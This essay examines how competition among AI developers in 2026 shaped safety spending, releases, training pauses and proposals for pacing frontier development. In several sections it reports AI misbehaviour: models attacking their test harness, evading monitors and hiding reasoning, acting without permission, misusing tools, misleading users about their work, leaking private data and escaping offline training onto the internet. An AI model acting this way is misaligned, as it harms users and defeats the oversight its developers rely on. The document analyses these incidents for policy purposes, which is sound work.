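Incidents can also increase safety spending during a race. After the Hugging Face break-in and the first signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It described the changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30. Help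 Net Security reports that the tighter security has caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is also putting more computing into understanding how its models reason, but denies that the changes are only a response to the break-in.

OpenAI's rivals were at least as close that August as they had been in the spring, so competition alone cannot explain when it chose to spend more. Its written threshold for hacking ability also seems to have mattered, because the company extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools after deciding that the model might have crossed it. A framework can evidently still affect what a developer does, even if it no longer includes a promise to pause.

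Some of the recent improvements in frameworks are probably due to the law. Five American developers published or expanded theirs as deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that the EU's AI Act covers, and kept its older framework for its own approach. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

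A company can more easily relax its voluntary safety policy without breaking the law if its legal compliance framework is a separate document. According to Zvi, Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework was weaker than its main policy and contained no binding rules on models used only inside the company. The law could prevent competition from eroding the precautions it covers, but on Calvin's account, Anthropic's framework would do little to restrain internal use.

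## How competition has affected release decisions

Developers keep most of their safety budgets private, but their release dates are public. If competition makes developers careless, they would test models for less time than before, publish safety reports late or not at all, and rush releases when a rival is about to launch. If they can resist the pressure, they would sometimes hold back a finished model even when the delay puts them at a real disadvantage. Both patterns have occurred, sometimes with the same product.

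In 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had a working version of its first Claude model but kept it private. Amodei has since explained that the company was afraid of setting off an arms race, according to NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*. After ChatGPT's release, Anthropic decided that the arms race had started anyway, and it launched Claude in March 2023. Amodei thinks the wait probably gained the world a few months and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he put the delay at roughly six months and said the company had been unsure of the model's safety properties. Both reasons could be true, but in the first account Anthropic ended the delay because of a rival's launch, not a test result.

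### Safety reports and testing times

Developers usually publish a safety report, or "system card", with a new model, describing the tests they ran and what they found. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, telling TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model". A copy of TechCrunch's article, steamdeveloper.pages.dev's *Open AI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), adds that leading developers seemed to have lowered their reporting standards in the preceding months, and that Google had been slow to publish its reports. OpenAI's excuse had some merit, since a weaker model adds less risk, but it let the company decide which of its models deserved a report.

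Safety reporting has been better for the best-known models of 2026. OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-6 Astra on launch day, September 3. It added sections on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and on its Dots agent as each came out later that month, according to the change log in OpenAI (2026). Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview even though most customers could not buy the model. New legal requirements may explain some of this, so punctual reports do not prove that developers feel less hurried.

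Testing times are harder to establish. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4. It launched Astra 27 days after August 7, when Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI had already run some tests on Astra by August 7. But it had less than a month to finish the extra safeguards for the first model it had put in its most dangerous class.

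OpenAI did get results in that time. It built a test based on the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through a target's software suppliers, though only in simulations.

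OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also admits that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously and was still investigating, but it released Astra. Without rivals, OpenAI could have finished the investigation first, though it might not have.

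On September 22 OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. It also changed the model's reported rate of false statements from 4.2 to 2.0 percent and then back, according to Live Science. Such mistakes are common in rushed work, but careful companies also make and correct them.

More time would not have solved every problem Anthropic described in its system card for Mythos Preview. The company found oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model, and extra weeks could have helped with those. But the model also did almost perfectly on many of the most objective tests, which extra time could not make informative, so Anthropic had to rely more on trends and on the opinions of its staff.

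### Rival launches in the autumn of 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. The table lists launches in the weeks before and after. The date listed for Sol and Luna is that of OpenAI's safety appendix.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | | |
| September 3 | | GPT-6 Astra | |
| September 8 | | | Muse agent (Meta) |
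| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | |
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | | |
| September 29 | | Dots agent | |
| October 7 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 interface for ChatGPT | |
| October 8 | | | Workplace agent (Google) |

Axios reported that Meta and Google also updated their leading models in the week of the Astra launch. The first week of October "did not look like a pause," according to International Business Times, which lists the launches from September 28 onwards.

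Anthropic and OpenAI each launched something on four days in this period, and they shared two of those days. The overlap could easily be chance, since two companies picking four of the 28 weekdays at random would share at least two about 9 percent of the time, and more often if both avoided Fridays and holidays. One of the shared dates also involved only a new interface.

Even if a company deliberately timed a release to clash with a rival's, that would not show that anyone had cut a test short, because the company could have finished its model early and held it for that day. Safety news can also draw attention away from a rival's launch. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) recounts that on September 1, within a few hours of Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "critical" level. Dates alone are therefore poor evidence of haste.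 Testimony about why a company chose a date is more useful, and there is some about Muse.

### Why Meta stopped waiting

Mark Zuckerberg said in a September 15 post that Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months for more safety testing and security reviews, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A later New York Times article, reprinted by The Indian Express as *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*, reported how the delay had ended.

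By about April, Meta had a version of its agent, Muse, that it could have released, but held it back because in tests with employees it sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy things from fraudulent websites. In August, a similar agent from Instinct, a 14-person start-up, began to grow popular. Zuckerberg told two of his top executives at a meeting that Muse was ready despite the risks, according to three people with knowledge of the meeting. Two of those three people said the executives knew about recent problems in testing, including one in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta launched Muse on September 8.

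Meta denies that it stopped waiting because of Instinct and points out that it had already delayed for months. That delay does not explain why Meta stopped waiting then. The anonymous sources may have had grievances, but the password incident suggests that Meta had not solved every problem by the time a rival appeared. If the sources are right, Meta was willing to wait only while it had little to lose by waiting.

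Meta's decision to release Muse early has benefited the company so far. The research firm Sensor Tower reports more than 6.6 million downloads and 1.8 million daily users. Muse has since given a user's address to a Facebook Marketplace seller without permission and read another user's private messages, but nobody has reported a disaster. OpenAI launched Dots three weeks after Muse. Other companies could reasonably conclude that Meta gained more by being early than it lost through Muse's mistakes.

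### What Anthropic gave up with Mythos

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, although the company's written safety policy did not require this. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general sale with extra safeguards. A less restricted version, Mythos 5, went only to selected partners at first, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

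In October Amodei gave this delay as an example of what Anthropic had given up for safety, saying that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He counted from February, when Anthropic first had models of this class, which makes the wait about four months. But every model needs some testing before release, so the deliberate part was probably closer to the two months between April and June. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months and rivals release theirs on schedule, a two-month delay could take away about a third of that period.

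Outsiders could confirm much of this story, because Anthropic had announced the model and other companies were using it. The danger was harder to judge. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi thought that selling the model to the general public would have caused chaos. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit weaknesses, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. If a rival was selling a comparable model, the wait hurt Anthropic's customers while attackers could use the rival's model instead.

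An unauthorised group got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches. While Anthropic restricted access to that model, it could still sell its weaker Opus models.

Gary Marcus criticized the June release in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, writing that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on, and pushed it out the door". He compared the episode to OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, a text generator that turned out to be harmless. The comparison is a little unfair, because Mythos Preview had already found real weaknesses in important software, and defenders used the delay to fix many of them. But Anthropic benefits when people believe its models are dangerously capable.

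### The training pauses of August and September

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work because of safety concerns. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a new report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) interpreted this as the two companies swapping their usual roles.

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Given these dates, Anthropic had probably stopped some training around the time it was saying it did not need to. Nobody outside could tell, and customers would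 hardly have noticed the pause because Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 that same week.

OpenAI's pause was only slightly easier to follow. It stopped certain training for two weeks and held some larger runs for longer. *Path to Astra* states that the company restarted a large run on August 28 while keeping some smaller experiments on hold. The Indian Express, however, reported in mid-September that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. That report may have been out of date or about a different run. People who wanted to know whether OpenAI had resumed its biggest project had to work it out from the company's blog posts.

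Competition may have encouraged these pauses as well as limited them. OpenAI had lost several senior safety staff, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Both companies were preparing to sell shares. Nolan thinks they were competing to look the most concerned about safety without slowing down enough to lose customers. Such competition would favour short, well-publicised pauses over long ones. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

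A second halt soon followed. On September 20, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline got onto the internet during training and used a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later, although its new rules allow 30 minutes to rule out a serious breach. Staff may have judged at first that the breach was minor. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and the use of tools by its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

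### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company had tried to make the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. It succeeded, but in tests the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission, used tools it was not supposed to, and misled people about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports.

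OpenAI deserves some credit for accepting the embarrassment of cancelling a flagship model a day before a conference, but the commercial cost was probably small. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days, and Sol and Luna for less than a week. A spokesperson said more models would come soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) notes that OpenAI can also reuse the underlying model as a starting point for further training. By November 17, Epoch AI had already tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

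An agent that ignores its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold it. A model that customers wanted but that endangered other people would be a harder test of a developer's willingness to withhold a release. Mythos Preview came closer to that case, because customers would have wanted its hacking skills and other people would have suffered the attacks.

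In 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests. Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported.

### The training run that Anthropic postponed

Anthropic's latest delay is the hardest to verify. In his November 30 essay, Amodei said the company had moved its next pretraining run from November to January so it could protect its model weights against theft and improve alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the move and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

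Tech Trenches calls the delay "a pause you cannot see", because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin. The blog also found that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in its October 26 filing, which said it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The earlier disclosure makes the essay look more like publicity, but it also makes the delay more believable, since a company can get into legal trouble for a false statement to investors.

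Customers lost nothing when Anthropic postponed the run. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and had finished training three other models between July and October. It could also use the chips meant for the postponed run for other work. Any harm from the delay will appear months from now, if Anthropic's next model comes out after a rival's. Even then, outsiders will struggle to tell how much this delay contributed, because many other things can hold up a model.

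The staff changes may be a larger sacrifice, because they took people away from making Claude more capable. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of employees to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Those who had already moved helped to fix a large backlog of security problems, after the company found more than 18,000 in its own systems.

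Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", the Associated Press reported. By his own account, though, Anthropic gave up more with Mythos and said much less about doing so at the time. Anthropic's share price rose, but according to Tech Trenches the stock was joining a set of global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it whatever they thought of the delay. The rise is therefore weaker evidence about the cost of the delay than it would otherwise be.

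### Private use before release

Release dates don't show when a company starts using a model internally. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, about six weeks before the limited release and 105 days before Fable 5 went on general sale. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff access, which it had never done before. During the months that customers waited for safeguards, the model could help Anthropic with its own research, so the company kept part of the lead that Amodei says it gave up.

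Some models help a developer compete without ever being released, so a count of releases misses them. Anthropic reportedly finished training Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024 but decided not to sell it. The decision had nothing to do with safety. According to an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Anthropic used the model to produce training data and feedback for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was much cheaper to run.

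Keeping a model private protects the public from criminals who might misuse it, but gives much less protection against a model that misbehaves by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, and that an unreleased model OpenAI has since deactivated played a key part in it. The model that got online in September was still in training. Staff can watch a private model more closely and shut it down faster than one with millions of users, but they may also give it access to the company's own computers and code.

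Competition can encourage a developer to delay a launch to avoid criticism but use the model to speed up its own research, because it looks careful while still moving ahead. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but that it has "an extremely high bar" for releasing them to users, which implies a lower bar for use by its own staff. ITPro reported that OpenAI did not say whether it planned to keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

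OpenAI has tightened its rules for internal use since the summer. It now requires an alignment evaluation before staff can use Astra and similar models, and it monitors everything the models do. Zuckerberg offers a different safeguard, saying that Meta uses most of its computing power to serve customers rather than to advance its own systems. That would limit how far Meta could get ahead in private, if outsiders could check it.

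Postponing a training run reduces both the private and the public risk, because there is no new model for anyone to use. Anthropic's postponement until January therefore reduces the private risk, which its delay of Mythos did not, though far fewer people can confirm the postponement.

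## Whether rivals can agree on a speed limit and check it

Anthropic did not need anyone's consent to postpone its training run, but slowing the whole race would require an agreement and a way for each developer to check that the others were keeping to it. In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps toward this: outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments such as China's. He wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in that order. By early December, the first step had begun, the second had produced a voluntary accord without a speed limit, and the third had produced a hotline.

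### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the step that makes any other promise about pacing verifiable. They are meant to check that a developer follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with some. *AI #197*, by thezvi, says OpenAI has announced "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

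Neither company lets them see everything an employee would. METR's October assessment of Anthropic shows some of what can go wrong, although a co-founder of the company described it as separate from the embedded programme, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the removals were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

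Such removals would matter less for a speed limit. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and an evaluator checking a limit would mainly have to publish whether the company had stayed under it. Inspectors can keep a company's methods secret and still report a violation, as long as the company cannot remove the verdict.

### The White House accord

The accord of September 29 is the nearest thing to an industry-wide agreement. Trump signed it with Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains its four layers of oversight:

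1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets any problems fixed.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and is responsible for seeing that the company acts on them.

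The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. But the accord names no common auditor and no method of testing, so each company can choose its own. It has no legal weight and only describes what companies "should" do (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). The signatories left open the possibility of turning the four steps into law later. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

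None of the four layers limits how fast a company may go. A developer whose controls worked could satisfy them all while doubling its pace. But the accord marked a change in the administration's attitude to outside evaluators. Eastland reports that officials had distrusted them because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI. A White House body has since told frontier developers to hire external auditors by December 31, so the accord may have more practical effect than its legal status suggests.

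### Pachocki's proposal to measure loss

A speed limit needs a measure of speed, and developers have as much trouble agreeing on one as on a definition of AGI. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what pacing means, and that policymakers will turn to a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

Earlier laws mostly relied on the size of the training run. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this was becoming a poor guide, because developers were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that were among the best in the world at release.

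In November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed using pretraining loss instead. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To measure its loss, a developer gives it text it has not seen before and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over n tokens, the loss is:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so OpenAI also calls the loss "log-perplexity". Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives a typical probability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the losses in this table, measured on the company's own code. The last column assumes natural logarithms, as in the formula.

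| Loss | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | Further abilities that nobody can yet name | About 50% |

The differences in probability are small, but the differences in what the models could do were enormous, and nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss. Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring. His example is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. Developers would then set the next limit.

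OpenAI's figures also show an acceleration that outsiders could not have measured from release dates. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the company's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and at a rate of 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one. If Pachocki is right about the next set of abilities, developers have little time to agree on a loss at which to stop.

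The new rate is based on less than a year of data, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly due to how OpenAI measured it. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and spending on computing, and less to automation. So a falling loss shows that a developer is speeding up, but not whether recursive self-improvement is the cause.

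### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees several drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main drawback is that loss covers only the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

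His best examples are OpenAI's own models. Their losses come from OpenAI, and their capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because OpenAI trained it to reason. If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, they could not have built GPT-4.5 but could have built o3, which scores 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives matching figures and adds that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to show the least a model can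 do, but not the most.

Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss could make models less safe. Developers who could not improve pretraining would probably do more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's automated tests found less misaligned behaviour in models with more pretraining; scores fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan admits that this is hard to interpret, since models that recognise a test may behave better in it. He also accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which supports Pachocki's reason for wanting a limit, even if loss is the wrong way to set it.

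Kaplan's examples show that a limit on loss alone would not work. But Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness of his measure, and he wanted to combine the measure with others. Kaplan would instead combine a capability score measured after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also add embedded auditors and a waiting period before a developer could use a new model to build its successors.

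Capability scores have problems too. Developers can tune models to benchmarks, just as Kaplan worries they would learn to manipulate loss once it became a target, and a model that deliberately did badly would look safe. A developer can track loss during pretraining, whereas a score taken after training comes too late to prevent anyone from building the model. An agreement that used both measures would be harder to cheat than one that used only one of them.

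Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The two figures are comparable only because OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token can't be compared directly. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests measuring loss per byte of text, which would solve that problem. Developers would still need test text that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI can hardly give its private code to every rival.

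### Limits on time and computing

A developer can also limit how it uses a model after training it. Anthropic now keeps each new frontier-advancing model out of its capability research for 14 days after training ends, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. He has proposed that the law require every frontier developer to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

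Suppose a developer takes 90 days to build each new model and needs that model to start on the next one. A 14-day wait before using each model would lengthen the cycle by about 16 percent, a 60-day wait would lengthen it by two-thirds, and a 90-day wait would double it. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime. Anthropic's rule is therefore useful mainly as practice for a longer wait.

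Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot see whether Anthropic observes the 14 days, and that the company decides for itself what counts as safety work. An embedded evaluator with access to records of how staff use each model could deal with the first problem. The second is harder, because the same experiment can serve safety and other purposes.

Computing power may be easier to audit. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job they run on their chips and let an independent auditor verify a public summary. The proposal would limit capability research to 15 percent of a company's computing power, compared with 64 percent in their example of a company without a limit. The company could use the freed chips to serve customers and so keep some of the value of its investment. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a limit starting in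 January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year.

In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that basic auditing would not stop a company determined to cheat. They think stronger measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing, a company that reported using 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent. A limit on that share also loosens as a company buys more chips. If its computing doubled, 15 percent would allow as much capability research as 30 percent did before.

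Several proposals in Congress would give the government some control over these decisions, though none had become law by early December. Hashim and colleagues describe three: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a speed limit because it would let the government restrict how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time if Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled in a year.

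### Antitrust law

A law would also remove the antitrust risk that companies face when they try to agree among themselves. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, may forbid. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint research only partial protection. The firm therefore thinks government involvement is important and companies may need new legislation.

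The waiver Amodei requested would let rivals discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a way to organise safety talks in the meantime.

Companies could avoid some of the legal risk if each adopted the same limit separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan. Lawyers might still ask whether the companies had decided separately, particularly if each waited for the others to go first. Publishing measurements carries much less legal risk. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all did so within a few weeks, without a formal agreement. Zvi had thought securities law might make Anthropic wait until December 14, when the quiet period after its share sale ends, but Kaplan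 published on December 4.

### What outsiders can observe

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, and their early treaties mostly restricted activities that each side could observe. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect. It still allowed underground tests, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the inspections needed to distinguish small ones from earthquakes. In 1972 the two countries froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not their warheads. Both then put more warheads on their missiles, much as Kaplan expects developers to do more reinforcement learning if they have to limit pretraining.

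Large data centres are about as easy to see as missile silos, since they take up a lot of land and electricity. But satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to help design the next model. Recursive self-improvement is even harder to observe, because it happens through ordinary research and with models that may never go on sale. Even with internal records and interviews, METR could not measure Anthropic's acceleration precisely. Faisal reports that the system with the lowest loss on Anthropic's curve is used only by Anthropic's staff.

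The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a more encouraging precedent. It let American and Soviet inspectors stay for years at the gates of a missile plant in the other country, where they checked what came out without learning everything about how the plant worked. Evaluators embedded with AI developers could similarly do their checks without learning every trade secret. But a missile has to leave the factory before anyone can use it, whereas a developer can use a model in the building where it was trained. Evaluators would need much more access than the missile inspectors had.

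### Developers outside the agreement

The White House accord does not cover Chinese developers, or others such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. If the signatories slowed down, some of these companies could catch up, though perhaps not as quickly as people fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind American companies, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow them.

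On this account, limiting American companies' computing or their use of AI in research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back from the public for longer might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. But it would not slow the growth of capability if American companies kept using those models themselves.

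Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, likewise expected American limits to slow China. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Whether American companies can slow down alone depends mostly on how much time safety research needs. Even the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for could use up the whole lead.

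China has shown little interest in Amodei's plan so far. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times as describing his call as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The newspaper also accused the United States of trying to hold back Chinese AI. China has a practical reason to refuse as well, because Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while it seeks Chinese cooperation.

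The two governments have agreed on one small practical measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed the steps the White House took to set it up around a Chinese state visit in September. The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an American company's agents accidentally broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it does not limit or verify anything. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban, but by then they had been negotiating over nuclear tests for nearly five years.
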